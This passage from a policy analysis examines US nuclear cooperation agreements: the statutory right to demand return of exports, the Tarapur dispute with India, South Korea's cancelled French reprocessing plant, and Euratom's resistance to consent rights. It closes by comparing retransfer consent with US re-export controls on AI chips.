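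A closer substitute was possible. Before the text was public, Just Security described a bilateral arrangement that would let the IAEA investigate undeclared activities while easing Saudi concerns about inspectors visiting sensitive government or cultural sites. The model Additional Protocol already allows "managed access", which lets a government cover equipment or restrict a route to protect secrets while inspectors answer their question. Concern about sensitive sites would justify limits on how inspectors carry out a visit, but it is a weak reason to deny them any right to visit.

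### If the IAEA left Saudi Arabia

The bilateral agreement relies on the IAEA to carry out both the ordinary and the additional inspections, so both would stop if the agency left the kingdom. The agreement therefore provides no fallback, and the United States would need another inspector to maintain the lasting safeguards that Section 123 requires.

The extra information could still make it easier to organise a replacement for the IAEA, since the new team could use the building descriptions, the list of US imports and the yearly updates. But Saudi Arabia must give these to the agency, so Washington would need to make sure it could get copies, including after the agency had left.

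Funding for the added inspections is also unsettled. Menton reports that the IAEA will be reimbursed for them and that the United States and Saudi Arabia "may" contribute. An inspection system that depends on the recipient's annual payment is easier to weaken than one with money set aside in advance. The two governments still have to write implementing arrangements for the bilateral agreement, which could settle the funding, provide for sharing records and name a replacement inspector. The United States will have its best chance to get those terms before the first shipment, while Saudi Arabia is still waiting for US equipment.

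## The right to demand return

If a recipient ends IAEA inspection, the United States can demand its exports back as well as arrange for other inspectors. US law has required most new agreements since 1978 to include this right of return, but the United States is not known to have formally invoked it.

### What the law requires

Under Section 123, an agreement must give the United States "the right to require the return" of what it has supplied if the partner "detonates a nuclear explosive device" or "terminates or abrogates" an IAEA safeguards agreement. The United States may then choose whether to use that right. The statute sets no deadline, procedure or price for the return.

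A detonation counts whatever the partner calls it, so this wording would have covered India's 1974 test, which India described as peaceful. But the partner has to detonate a device, so a country that built a dozen bombs and tested none would not meet this condition.

The safeguards trigger also applies only when a country terminates or abrogates its safeguards agreement. Hiding material from inspectors violates the agreement without ending it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008), a comparison of US and Indian positions, describes the trigger more broadly than the text does, as terminating or violating an agreement. Washington could argue that a serious violation amounts to abrogation, but the partner would dispute it. The partner could dispute the trigger even after withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A comprehensive safeguards agreement then lapses under its own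 terms, so the partner could claim that it had terminated the treaty's obligations but not the safeguards agreement.

The statute does not require a right of return for several other breaches, including retransferring or reprocessing material without consent.

The right to demand return covers what the United States supplied and any special nuclear material made with it. The clause does not mention training or design knowledge, which a recipient cannot return.

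US agreements with nuclear-weapon states do not have to include the right to demand return. Kerr and Nikitin explain that only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. India first tested in 1974, so its agreement had to include the right. *India and the US-India Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, an analysis from the Indian defence institute IDSA, notes that Congress had exempted India from one of the nine requirements but not from the right of return, which became a sticking point in the talks.

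### What individual agreements add

Negotiators can widen the statutory right or make it harder to use. The Emirati agreement also allows return if the Emirates break their promise not to enrich or reprocess, and Euratom's allows it, with compensation, if a tribunal ends certain controls. Terms can differ widely even for the same country, as in the two US agreements with India, one from before the 1978 act and one after. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) reprints the earlier one, which covered only the Tarapur power station near Bombay.

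| | Tarapur agreement, 1963 | Section 123, since 1978 | US-India agreement, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What opens the right | A breach of India's guarantees or the safeguards article that India does not correct within a reasonable time | A nuclear detonation, or the end of an IAEA safeguards agreement | The end of cooperation, for any reason |
| Who holds it | United States | United States | Either side |
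| Compensation | None stated for a return after a breach | None stated | Fair market value and the costs of removal, paid before anything leaves |
| Deadline for the demand | None stated | None stated | The date on which the agreement terminates |

The 1963 clause had the advantage of covering any uncorrected breach of the main promises, including military use and unauthorised retransfer. The same agreement also required India to return US-supplied material on request, for payment at current US prices, if the two governments could not agree on terms for IAEA inspection and one of them ended the agreement. They did agree, and IAEA inspection took effect in January 1971, so that provision lost its purpose.

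The 2008 US-India agreement does not mention nuclear tests, so each government could describe it to its own legislature in the way it preferred and still be accurate. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Prime Minister Manmohan Singh telling parliament that the agreement did not affect India's right to test. The State Department told Congress that the United States could demand its exports back if India conducted a test.

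The two governments also disagreed about how quickly cooperation could end. The agreement ends one year after written notice, and the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission said cooperation "cannot be stopped abruptly". The State Department answered that it could give notice and stop cooperating immediately. Varadarajan (2007), an Indian journalist, concluded that Washington could give notice of termination and demand return at the same time. The agreement's text mostly supports the State Department and Varadarajan. It calls for consultations, but it lets the side that wants to leave decide alone that they cannot succeed.

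Getting the items out of India would take longer. After a demand for return:

1. The two governments consult again, with special consideration for keeping India's reactors running.
2. They agree on the quantities, the method of return and the compensation.
3. They satisfy themselves that the transfer is safe for both countries and for any country on the route.
4. The United States pays, and only then can it remove anything.

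Chellaney (2007), in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*, dismissed the consultations as "nothing but public relations" because they could not stop the United States. That is fair about the notice, but India could delay removal indefinitely by refusing to agree on a price. If the two sides disagree, the agreement provides only for negotiation, with no arbitrator to set the price.

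The deadline creates a different risk for the United States, which would lose the right of return if it let the agreement end without first demanding return. Most US controls, including those on reprocessing and retransfer, continue after the agreement ends, but the return clause does not. The Japanese agreement, by contrast, preserves the right of return after termination.

India was most concerned about its fuel. The United States had promised to support a reserve that would protect India's reactors from supply disruptions for their working lives. If the United States demanded the return of its fuel after a nuclear test, India could lose the US-supplied part of that reserve just when it needed it. Varadarajan (2007), in *India will stick to `rights-based’ approach on reprocessing*, reported that Indian negotiators called ownership of imported fuel a red line.

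The final text says the return provisions are not meant to detract from India's rights under the fuel assurances. Yet US officials told Congress that those assurances were not meant to "insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". The two governments therefore signed a return clause while disagreeing about India's rights after a nuclear test, the situation in which the United States was most likely to use the clause.

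### Cut-offs, leases and take-back

A supplier has other ways to limit what a recipient holds, and most are easier to carry out than a forced return.

The United States can stop future exports, and Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act requires it to do so after certain breaches unless the President waives the requirement. A cut-off does not need the recipient's help, but it has no effect on what the recipient already has, so a country with ten years of fuel in storage could ignore it for most of a decade.

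A supplier can also lease fuel instead of selling it. India bought the Tarapur fuel and kept title to it under the 1963 agreement. Under a lease, the supplier would remain the owner and the fuel would go back on an agreed date, even without a breach. The State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, from the 1970s, recommended "fuel buy-back and exchange, and possible leasing" as inducements for recipients to accept tighter controls. Leasing removes the argument about compensation because the supplier already owns the fuel. However, a recipient can still refuse to return it.

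Voluntary take-back is different because the recipient usually wants the fuel to leave. The United States took back used fuel from foreign research reactors until its policy lapsed, and in 1994 GAO found that the delay in renewing the policy was harming US non-proliferation goals. Reactor operators had warned that they were running short of storage, and two had sent highly enriched fuel for reprocessing because the United States would not take it. Some reactors that had converted to low-enriched fuel might also switch back to highly enriched fuel.

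### Whether the United States has ever used the right

Probably no country has triggered the US right to demand return, at least under the 1978 wording. The countries most likely to have done so had no agreement with that wording in force at the time. India's 1974 test came four years before Congress required agreements to include the right, and its next tests, in 1998, came five years after the Tarapur agreement expired. North Korea ended IAEA inspection but had no 123 agreement.

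It is less certain whether the United States has used the right under older agreements. Some, like the one for Tarapur, had return clauses with broader triggers, and officials could have cited them in diplomatic notes that remain secret. A private warning that Washington might demand its exports back would be even harder to trace. The record is therefore good evidence that the United States has not publicly enforced the right, but weaker evidence that it has never used the right as a threat.

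### Tarapur

India's Tarapur nuclear power station is the best test of this right because the United States had a return clause, a serious dispute with India and a large amount of material at stake. General Electric built the station's two reactors, which had a combined output of about 380 megawatts. By 1971 the United States had supplied about 83 tonnes of enriched uranium. India agreed to run the station only on US-supplied enriched uranium and the plutonium made from it, and the United States agreed to sell all the enriched uranium the station needed until 1993.

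The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used US heavy water. The Tarapur return clause did not cover CIRUS, and the United States did not press its separate complaint about the heavy water. After the test, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* advised officials to wait until they had finished seeking Indian assurances about Tarapur. Senator Abraham Ribicoff later described the failure to protest as a major concession, according to the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980).

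The main dispute followed the 1978 act, which gave recipients two years to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards or lose US supplies. India refused, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected licences for about 38 tons of fuel. President Carter overrode the commission by executive order in 1980, and Congress narrowly failed to block the shipments. The United States was still shipping fuel in March 1979, so the mid-1970s date given for the US cut-off in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (Chellaney, 2010) is too early.

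The two governments discussed their options in Washington in October 1980. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* records that Eric Gonsalves, the senior Indian official, asked whether it might be better to set the nuclear relationship aside. Thomas Pickering, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States would greatly prefer not to discuss ending it so soon. They talked about fuel deliveries, reprocessing and India's shrinking storage space, but according to the telegram, neither side raised the return of the used fuel.

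India wanted to reprocess that fuel and use the plutonium in later reactors. The 1963 agreement allowed reprocessing in India after a "joint determination" that safeguards could work effectively. Pickering said both governments had to approve, and that Washington was unlikely to. Gonsalves said India's legal position was the opposite. He also wondered aloud whether India should simply go ahead. Pickering warned that this would end the nuclear relationship bitterly.

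According to an April 1981 newspaper report archived by Papers Past, an aide to President Reagan had told Indian officials that the United States would retain control of the used fuel even after abandoning the 1963 agreement. Both governments denied that the United States had decided to cancel the agreement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India, US likely to part ways on nuclear accord*. They settled on a substitute supplier after the United States proposed in July 1982 that France provide the fuel while the agreement stayed in force in every other respect, as India's foreign minister told the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 1982).

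The United States probably could not lawfully have demanded the material back. The clause required an Indian breach, and India had not used Tarapur's plutonium in a weapon. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief written nine years before the agreement expired, argued that India was already in breach because it claimed it would be free to use the plutonium as it liked after 1993. If so, Washington could have given India a reasonable time to withdraw the claim and then demanded return. But the brief's summary does not include return among its remedies, which are suspending French deliveries, ending the agreement and calling in aid loans.

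India's Gonsalves had told Pickering that late fuel deliveries could put the United States in default. The United States would have found it hard to present a demand for return as the remedy for an Indian breach while India was accusing it of breaking its own promise to supply fuel.

The used fuel also gave India some leverage. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the Senate in 1980 that the fuel contained more than 1,000 kg of plutonium and was "a kind of hostage". India's position was that if US deliveries stopped, it could do what it wanted with the plutonium. Rowen called this blackmail. The United States was under pressure to keep supplying fuel so that India would leave the plutonium alone, and did not use a return clause to threaten India.

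The spent fuel stayed at Tarapur. The 1963 agreement required India to store surplus material there unless the two sides agreed otherwise, and they did not. In 2007 Indian officials told Varadarajan that the United States had neither taken the fuel back nor let India reprocess it. India Environment Portal's *India should have right to reprocess spent fuel* quotes an Indian official making the same complaint: "We're at a loss as to what to do with it."

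At Tarapur, the consent right had more effect than the return clause. Withholding consent required no action by the United States and kept the plutonium inside highly radioactive fuel, where it was harder to use. The burden of storing the fuel fell on India, and the experience made India insist on explicit reprocessing rights in the 2007 negotiations.

### Taiwan, Dalat and Iran

In three other cases, US-supplied material either left a country or stayed there for reasons that had little to do with the statutory clause.

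The earliest case was at Dalat, in South Vietnam, where the United States evacuated the fuel from a research reactor in 1975 as North Vietnamese forces advanced. A few weeks later, this would have been impossible. Congress had not yet created the statutory right to demand return, but the operation did not depend on a legal demand because an allied government still held the site and let the Americans in.

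US-supplied research reactor fuel remained in Iran after the 1979 revolution. The Federation of American Scientists lists the pre-revolutionary agreement among those that lapsed. Under the 1978 wording, neither a change of government, even to a hostile one, nor concealing nuclear work from inspectors triggers the right to demand return. Even with a valid claim, the United States would have had no practical way to collect the fuel after the two countries broke off relations.

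Taiwan is the closest of the three to a successful forced return. Nuclear material left the island under US pressure around 1988, when Washington moved to stop suspected weapons work. But Taiwan had neither tested a device nor ended IAEA safeguards, and its agreement predated the 1978 act, according to Kerr and Nikitin's list. An older contractual right may have supported the US request, but Taiwan's dependence on the United States for security better explains why it complied, since India's agreement had a return clause and India kept everything.

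In all three cases, what happened to the material depended on access and political influence. The United States recovered it where the local authorities cooperated.

### Why a demand would be hard to carry out

Fresh uranium fuel is fairly easy to return because it is only weakly radioactive. Used fuel is so radioactive that it has to travel in heavy shielded containers, with the agreement of every country on the route. If the recipient has reprocessed the used fuel, the separated plutonium is easier to move but much easier to hide.

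US law also complicates the return of used fuel. Congress has procedures for reviewing plans to store or dispose of foreign used fuel in the United States. The law on cooperation with India, published by GovInfo, bars used fuel from India's civilian reactors from entering the country without that review. Even if India agreed to return the fuel, the administration could still have to persuade Congress to accept it.

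A reactor is even harder to return. Years of operation make its steel and concrete radioactive, and it can't be unplugged and shipped the way chips can. Removing the pressure vessel would destroy the plant. The United States could perhaps ask for pumps and other replaceable parts, but it would need the recipient's engineers to remove them.

Removing the fuel or the reactor would also cut off electricity. Suppose a station the size of Tarapur runs 70 percent of the time and replacement power costs $50 per megawatt-hour:

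380 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.70 × $50 ≈ $117 million a year

Under the 2008 agreement, India could argue that the United States had to cover this as a cost of removal, in addition to the value of the plant. The price and operating rate are invented, but the US government would still have to ask Congress to approve a large payment to a country that had just tested a nuclear weapon.

The recipient can also refuse. Both statutory triggers involve a government that has already decided to accept international condemnation, and one that has just tested a bomb is unlikely to honor a treaty obligation to hand over its plutonium. The United States could impose sanctions or threaten force, but it could do either without a return clause.

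### Whether the clause is only symbolic

These obstacles support the view that the clause is mostly symbolic. The United States had a return clause with India for 30 years and apparently never invoked it, even during the worst of the Tarapur dispute. Where material did leave a recipient country, other forms of influence are enough to explain why.

Yet India treated the clause as more than symbolic in 2007. Its negotiators bargained for compensation, consultations and protection for their fuel reserve, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought the right was worthless. Chellaney objected that by accepting the clause India had "lent legitimacy" to the dubious idea that a supplier could end cooperation retroactively, an objection that makes sense only if legal legitimacy matters.

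A return clause would make it easier for the United States to justify sanctions against a recipient that refuses to return fuel, and to ask other suppliers not to replace the fuel. Without the clause, a recipient that bought its fuel can say that it is keeping its own property. Under the clause, it breaks a specific promise if it keeps the fuel after receiving a valid demand and, where the agreement requires it, an offer of payment. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India* adds that the right to reclaim plutonium helps protect the United States from the accusation that it violated its own obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

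A demand for return might also limit what the recipient could lawfully do with the material, even if the material is never sent back. An observer quoted in the Arms Control Association's *India, U.S. Agree on Terms for Reprocessing* argued that the United States could halt Indian reprocessing of US-obligated fuel by exercising the right of return. India would then have to either stop or openly defy the demand. But the agreement already lets the United States suspend its consent to reprocessing in exceptional circumstances, so the return clause adds a second legal route to much the same result.

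The evidence for deterrence is weaker. A government considering a nuclear test would expect to lose future fuel supplies, foreign investment and diplomatic support. A demand for return, which it could resist for years, probably adds little to these losses. The exception is a country that relies on a large stock of imported fresh fuel, which is valuable and practical to ship. That may be why India fought hardest over its fuel reserve.

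Negotiators could make the right more useful by offering an alternative to shipment. The New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, which discusses what should happen after a country breaches the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calls for the "elimination or return" of supplied items. Elimination could mean permanently disabling a reactor on site or diluting highly enriched uranium until it is unsuitable for weapons. Both would still require access, but disabling a reactor would avoid having to transport it and find somewhere to put it.

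## What gives the clauses force

A recipient that already holds the fuel can refuse to send it back, and it can reprocess without asking. US rights restrain it only if ignoring them would cost it something. The argument that they do rests on four premises:

1. The United States can detect a breach.
2. It is willing to act on what it finds.
3. The recipient still needs US supply.
4. No other supplier will replace what the United States withholds.

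A rough formula combines them:

expected cost of a breach = chance of detection × chance of a cut-off × value of US supply × share that nobody else would replace

Suppose US supply is worth $1 billion to the recipient, the chance of detecting a violation is 80 percent, and the chance that Washington then cuts off supply is 50 percent. If nobody else would sell, the expected cost of a violation is $400 million. If other suppliers would replace 90 percent of the goods, it falls to $40 million under the same agreement. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out consequences beyond nuclear trade, such as damage to an alliance. But because the factors multiply, the threat of a cut-off has almost no force if any one of them is very low.

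### Detecting a breach

Some breaches are hard to miss, such as a nuclear test or the expulsion of inspectors. But the United States would need good records to notice a quiet retransfer, and GAO's 2011 audit found that it did not have them. GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996) had already noted that the agreement would not correct the limits of the US tracking system.

Europe's arrangements also leave much of the detection to the recipient. If the IAEA stopped applying safeguards there, cooperation could continue under Euratom's safeguards alone, according to the European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995).

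Warning can come from diplomats and intelligence as well as from inspection. The declassified records collected by Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, show that the United States learned of South Korea's plans this way. In July 1974 the embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons. Within months, a French diplomat confirmed that France was negotiating to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant. A foreign purchase involves people in other countries who may talk about it, a risk that a government doesn't run when it diverts material from its own storeroom.

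### The Section 129 cut-off

Congress tried to settle the question of willingness in advance. Under Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act, added in 1978, exports of nuclear material, equipment and sensitive technology must stop if the President finds that a partner has done any of several things since 10 March 1978. The triggers in the U.S. Code are much broader than those for the right of return:

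| Conduct | Must the agreement give a right of return? | Does Section 129 require a cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| A non-nuclear-weapon state detonates a nuclear device | Yes | Yes |
| It terminates or abrogates IAEA safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| It materially violates its IAEA safeguards agreement | No | Yes |
| It does nuclear work of direct significance for making a bomb, and makes too little progress towards stopping | No | Yes |
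| Any partner materially violates its 123 agreement, for example by a serious unauthorised retransfer | No | Yes |
| Any partner helps a non-nuclear-weapon state with bomb-related nuclear work, and makes too little progress towards stopping | No | Yes |
| Any partner agrees to transfer reprocessing equipment or technology to the control of a non-nuclear-weapon state | No | Yes, with exceptions for arrangements the United States has joined |

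The last trigger targets alternative suppliers. A country that sells a reprocessing plant risks losing its own imports from the United States, which deters it only if it values those imports.

The cut-off is less automatic than it appears in the table. It requires a presidential finding, for which the section sets no deadline. A President who prefers not to act can judge that a violation was not "material". Even after an adverse finding, the President can waive the cut-off by determining that it would seriously harm US non-proliferation aims or otherwise jeopardise the common defence and security.

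The President must send Congress the reasons for a waiver, which takes effect after 60 days of continuous session unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Until 2008, Congress could block a waiver with a concurrent resolution. The law that approved the agreement with India changed this, so the President can now veto an attempt to block a waiver.

India's 1998 tests fit the first trigger, yet ten years later Congress approved nuclear trade with India. A President can also continue supply before any finding, as Carter did at Tarapur. Section 129 makes a breach more awkward to overlook because the President has to argue publicly for a waiver, but the President may still not want to act.

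A separate ban, added in 2005, applies to governments that the State Department identifies as sponsors of terrorism. It also stops US agencies from approving retransfers to those countries, so another recipient could not get consent to pass US-supplied fuel on to them. The President can waive this ban too.

### South Korea's French reprocessing plant

South Korea gave up its plan to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from France in 1976 under US pressure, although the United States had no contractual right to forbid the purchase. In 1975, when it was planning the purchase, South Korea was also building up a nuclear power programme with US reactors and negotiating for a Canadian one. US intelligence had concluded that President Park Chung-hee wanted nuclear weapons. US officials calculated that the plant could separate 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three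 bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

Washington first relied on its consent rights. In June 1975 it sent Seoul a note interpreting their existing agreement as giving Washington a veto over reprocessing fuel from US-supplied reactors. Seoul accepted this within weeks. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, White House staff members Lodal and Elliott described the US reading to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger as "our tortured interpretation" of the text. Canada also secured a veto over reprocessing fuel from the reactors it had supplied.

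Together, the two vetoes would have left the French plant with little fuel it could lawfully process, unless South Korea bought reactors from someone else. Washington still wanted the plant cancelled. Some members of Congress regarded such promises as "paper assurances", and Seoul could break them once the plant existed.

**Reactor finance** was the most explicit source of pressure. South Korea wanted US government credit for Kori-2, its second US-built reactor. It asked for a $132 million loan from the Export-Import Bank, which finances US exports, and $117 million in other credits and guarantees, according to a State Department memo published by the National Security Archive. Congressional committees had warned that they were unlikely to approve the money unless Seoul dropped its planned reprocessing plant.

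The threat did not work at first. On 8 September the US ambassador, Richard Sneider, told the acting foreign minister that Seoul was jeopardising the loan. On 23 October the minister replied that cancellation was impossible "at this stage". *Korean Reprocessing*, a State Department memo (Habib and Lord, 1975), judged that Seoul thought Washington was bluffing and expected to find other suppliers. It recommended repeating the threat in Kissinger's name and asking Canada to apply pressure at the same time. Kissinger approved a tougher approach on 2 December.

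Canada's planned reactor sale then gave Seoul a second reason to cancel the plant. Canada had not directly asked for cancellation when Habib and Lord wrote their memo in November. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), Canada now said that it could not sell the reactor without assurances that South Korea would not build the plant. That December, Seoul asked what nuclear aid the United States would offer in return for cancellation. A State Department cable from January shows that the two reactor deals had become linked. It records a US official telling a South Korean counterpart that Canada worried about how its parliament would react if the Canadian sale went ahead but the Kori-2 loan did not. Seoul declared the French purchase indefinitely postponed and signed the Canadian agreement on 26 January 1976, as The Korea Times (2008) reported.

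**Fuel** played a smaller part. The approach Habib and Lord recommended expressly ruled out breaking the supply contracts for Kori-1 and Kori-2. Lodal and Elliott did expect a Korean concession to improve the prospects for licensing a fuel shipment to Kori-1, which implied some pressure. But the main fuel-related lever was the veto over reprocessing spent fuel.

**The alliance** is the hardest lever to assess. The same memo ruled out threats to the security relationship but advised telling Seoul that cancellation was of "key importance" to relations as a whole. South Korea depended on US troops, so it could have inferred that its security was at stake without an explicit threat. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* summarises a CIA report that gives friction with the United States as Park's reason for ending the French talks.

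Historians disagree about how much the pressure achieved. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, describe one group that credits stronger US security guarantees together with the threat of sanctions, and another that argues Seoul was willing to give up the plant in return for concessions and delayed to get better ones. Choi and Lee add that Seoul worked with France's atomic energy commission to get as much as it could from Washington. There is some support for the bargaining view in the records, which show that South Korea's ambassador conceded in October that cancellation "might be necessary" if Washington insisted.

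The timing suggests that pressure over reactor supply, including its financing, decided the outcome. Seoul withstood the loan threat in October, when it still expected to buy elsewhere, but gave way after Canada attached the same condition. The alliance probably made both threats more serious, but it was in place throughout, so it explains the change between October and January less well.

French officials also helped by saying they would accept cancellation if the French company Saint-Gobain recovered the roughly $4 million it had spent. That was less than 2 percent of the credit at stake for Kori-2. In *State Department telegram 299089*, Kissinger stressed that the United States was not trying to keep France out of the Korean market for reactors and fuel fabrication, so France could give up the dangerous sale and still compete for the larger ones.

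Even with these advantages, US officials hesitated. Sneider, who had earlier urged a firm approach, wrote in one cable that he was "reluctant" to force a major confrontation with Park. The result was also narrower than it first appeared. According to the CIA report, Park did not suspend the weapons programme until December 1976, although History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* recounts that Kissinger had agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow".

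South Korea had not broken its agreement by ordering the plant. The case therefore shows how suppliers can stop a purchase while the buyer is waiting for reactors, but it is weaker evidence of how they could punish a breach by a country that already has what it needs.

### Europe's resistance to new consent rights

Euratom was in a much stronger position when Congress demanded new consent rights in 1978. Its members had their own nuclear industries and, GAO reported, saw the US terms as intruding on their sovereign decisions about fuel. Slow US approvals of individual requests made them more suspicious.

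Congress had anticipated the problem and included an exception in the U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures* for a "group of nations" that agreed to negotiate. For two years, the United States could license exports to the group without the new guarantees on retransfer and reprocessing. After that, the President could extend the exception if ending cooperation would seriously harm US non-proliferation aims or security. Successive presidents extended it every year until the old agreement expired at the end of 1995. The law allowed a cut-off for about 15 years, but they judged each time that it would do more harm than Europe's refusal.

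Formal negotiations began only in March 1992 and took 15 sessions. In early 1994 the European Commission urged Washington to waive the disputed requirements. That June, Secretary of State Warren Christopher refused but promised flexibility. By then both sides faced a deadline that the annual extensions could not postpone. Without a new agreement by that date, the trade would have to stop.

The Commission told European governments that the EU was "no longer dependent" on the United States in the nuclear sector. But it estimated that a lapse lasting many years could put up to 10 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor) of European business at risk, along with a similar amount of potential US business. Much of the European business at risk was the reprocessing of used fuel for Japan and Switzerland. Some of that fuel was US-obligated and could not travel to Europe without an agreement in force.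 Shipments of such material from Japan stopped when the old agreement expired.

The United States therefore had leverage over Europe through fuel it had supplied to other countries years earlier, even though Europe needed less and less new US fuel. The leverage was limited. The Commission noted that most of the foreign fuel was already in Europe and expected a short lapse to do little damage. About 106 of the 341 tonnes of plutonium in the EU (31 percent) were also US-obligated, and would stay there whatever happened to trade.

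The new agreement took effect on 12 April 1996, after a gap of just over three months. The United States obtained consent rights that satisfied its law, and Europe obtained standing permission to reprocess. The Commission described this permission as "de facto" irrevocable in normal circumstances. To suspend it, the United States would need objective evidence of a fundamental breach of non-proliferation rules, or of a serious and direct threat to a plant's safeguards or security. A disagreement over whether Europe should be reprocessing would not be enough.

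Europe ended up with more freedom over retransfers than before, because it received standing consent for exports to listed countries instead of having to ask each time.

The Commission had reason to play down its concessions because it was trying to persuade European governments to approve the deal, but GAO's analysis supports its account. GAO found that the operative texts use phrases such as "may proceed" rather than the words "consent" and "approval". It accepted that this met the requirements of Section 123. In 1988 GAO had concluded that Japan's advance consents did not meet those requirements, but Congress let that agreement take effect and did not change the law afterwards.

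South Korea gave up its plant within about eight months of the first US note, whereas Europe held out for 18 years and then accepted a consent right that the United States can hardly use. The difference came from how much each depended on outside suppliers, not from the wording of US law. South Korea needed reactors and credit, and the other suppliers were cooperating with Washington. Europe could supply itself and was one of those suppliers.

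### How much the United States still supplies

The US position in the market has weakened since then. Varnum's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation* (2012) said that the American role had declined "precipitously" and that the US industry had become heavily dependent on imports. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* (2014) described a falling market share and concluded that US influence over other countries' nuclear trade appeared limited. Later sales show little sign of a recovery. India has bought no US reactor under its 2008 agreement, and no American company is among the listed bidders for Saudi Arabia's first power reactors.

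The US share of worldwide reactor sales is only a rough guide to US leverage over a particular country. A utility with US-built reactors may need American parts and services for decades, even if American companies win no new orders elsewhere. Counting reactors by the seller's nationality also misses US technology inside foreign designs. Under the reported settlement with Westinghouse, for instance, South Korea's companies would buy goods and services from Westinghouse for each reactor they export.

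Some recipients also want US approval more than US goods. Varnum cites Turkey, whose agreement was signed in 2000 but didn't enter into force until 2008. In between, the United States waited for Turkey to tighten its export controls, after investigators linked Turkish nationals to the Pakistani smuggling network of A. Q. Khan. Turkey could have bought reactors from other suppliers, but they couldn't provide a US endorsement. This influence is greatest before an agreement takes effect, however, because the United States can't withhold its endorsement once it has given it.

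Washington could instead try to get other suppliers to adopt stricter export terms. Varnum discusses proposals to give foreign companies access to the US nuclear market, including loan guarantees, only if their governments do so. Varnum doubts that a country such as France would believe the threat, because the US and French nuclear industries depend on each other. The Korean case suggests that a supplier will give up a sale more readily when the sale is small and the supplier can still compete for larger ones. It would be harder to persuade a supplier to give up the sale of a full-scale enrichment or reprocessing plant.

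### Whether unused rights still matter

Defenders of the clauses can answer that a right the United States never exercises could still be working well, if recipients ask only for what they expect to get. Counting cut-offs and refusals would then be the wrong way to measure the clauses' effect.

Europe's long resistance gives this some support, since governments would hardly have fought for so long over rights they expected to make no difference. The Commission said that the industry needed long-term stability and worried that US consent rights could expand unpredictably. But a consent right can cause burdensome delay and paperwork without preventing anything dangerous.

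South Korea provides more direct evidence, because the records show what officials said before and after Seoul accepted the US veto. Earlier in 1975, a senior official had told Canada's ambassador that the French plant would process fuel from US-supplied reactors. After Seoul accepted the veto, officials called the plant a "learning tool" and a training facility. The consent right seems to have changed how Seoul justified the plant, although stopping the purchase took other pressure.

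A simpler explanation for the lack of disputes is that most recipients are US allies with ordinary power programmes and never wanted to do what the clauses forbid. Either explanation would result in few refusals, so the lack of disputes does not show which is correct.

Documents from recipient governments could help show whether the need for US consent restrained them, especially records of plans that officials abandoned because they expected Washington to object. Such records may be rare; Burr notes that South Korean records of Park's decisions on nuclear weapons may not exist. Changes in the rules offer another test. If the need for consent had been holding Japan back, its requests and plans for reprocessing should have grown after it received advance consent in 1988, compared with those of similar countries that still had to ask each time. No growth would suggest that Japan had not wanted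 more, or that Washington had been approving everything anyway.

The cleanest comparison would be between US-obligated and unobligated fuel held by the same utility. Suppose a utility owns 50 tonnes of US-obligated used fuel and 50 tonnes of similar fuel without US conditions. If it sends 40 tonnes of the unobligated fuel for reprocessing but only 5 tonnes of the obligated fuel, the consent right probably affects its choices. If it sends about the same amount of each, the right probably matters little. Researchers would have to allow for the age of the fuel, other suppliers' conditions and any swaps of obligations between the two stocks. They would also need figures for individual facilities, which Euratom's annual reports to Washington do not contain.

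## Re-export control of AI chips compared with retransfer consent

US rules on AI chips already contain a counterpart to retransfer consent. Since 19 November 2026, a Japanese company that owns advanced Nvidia chips has needed a US licence to sell them to an Indonesian buyer, much as Japan needs US consent to send US-supplied fuel to a third country. Japan accepted the nuclear restriction in an agreement, whereas the chip restriction comes from US regulations that apply to whoever holds the chips, whether or not their government agrees.

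### Controls that continue after export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which change the end user or end use within a foreign country. If a data centre in Malaysia bought chips from an American company, selling them to a Thai company would be a re-export, and selling them to another Malaysian company would be an in-country transfer. Each sale could need its own licence, which the data centre would have to apply for. Nuclear retransfer consent likewise covers both shipments abroad and transfers to unauthorised persons within the recipient country.

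US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made elsewhere, as CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). US export controls apply to these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Section 123's rule on US know-how is narrower, covering only sensitive nuclear technology.

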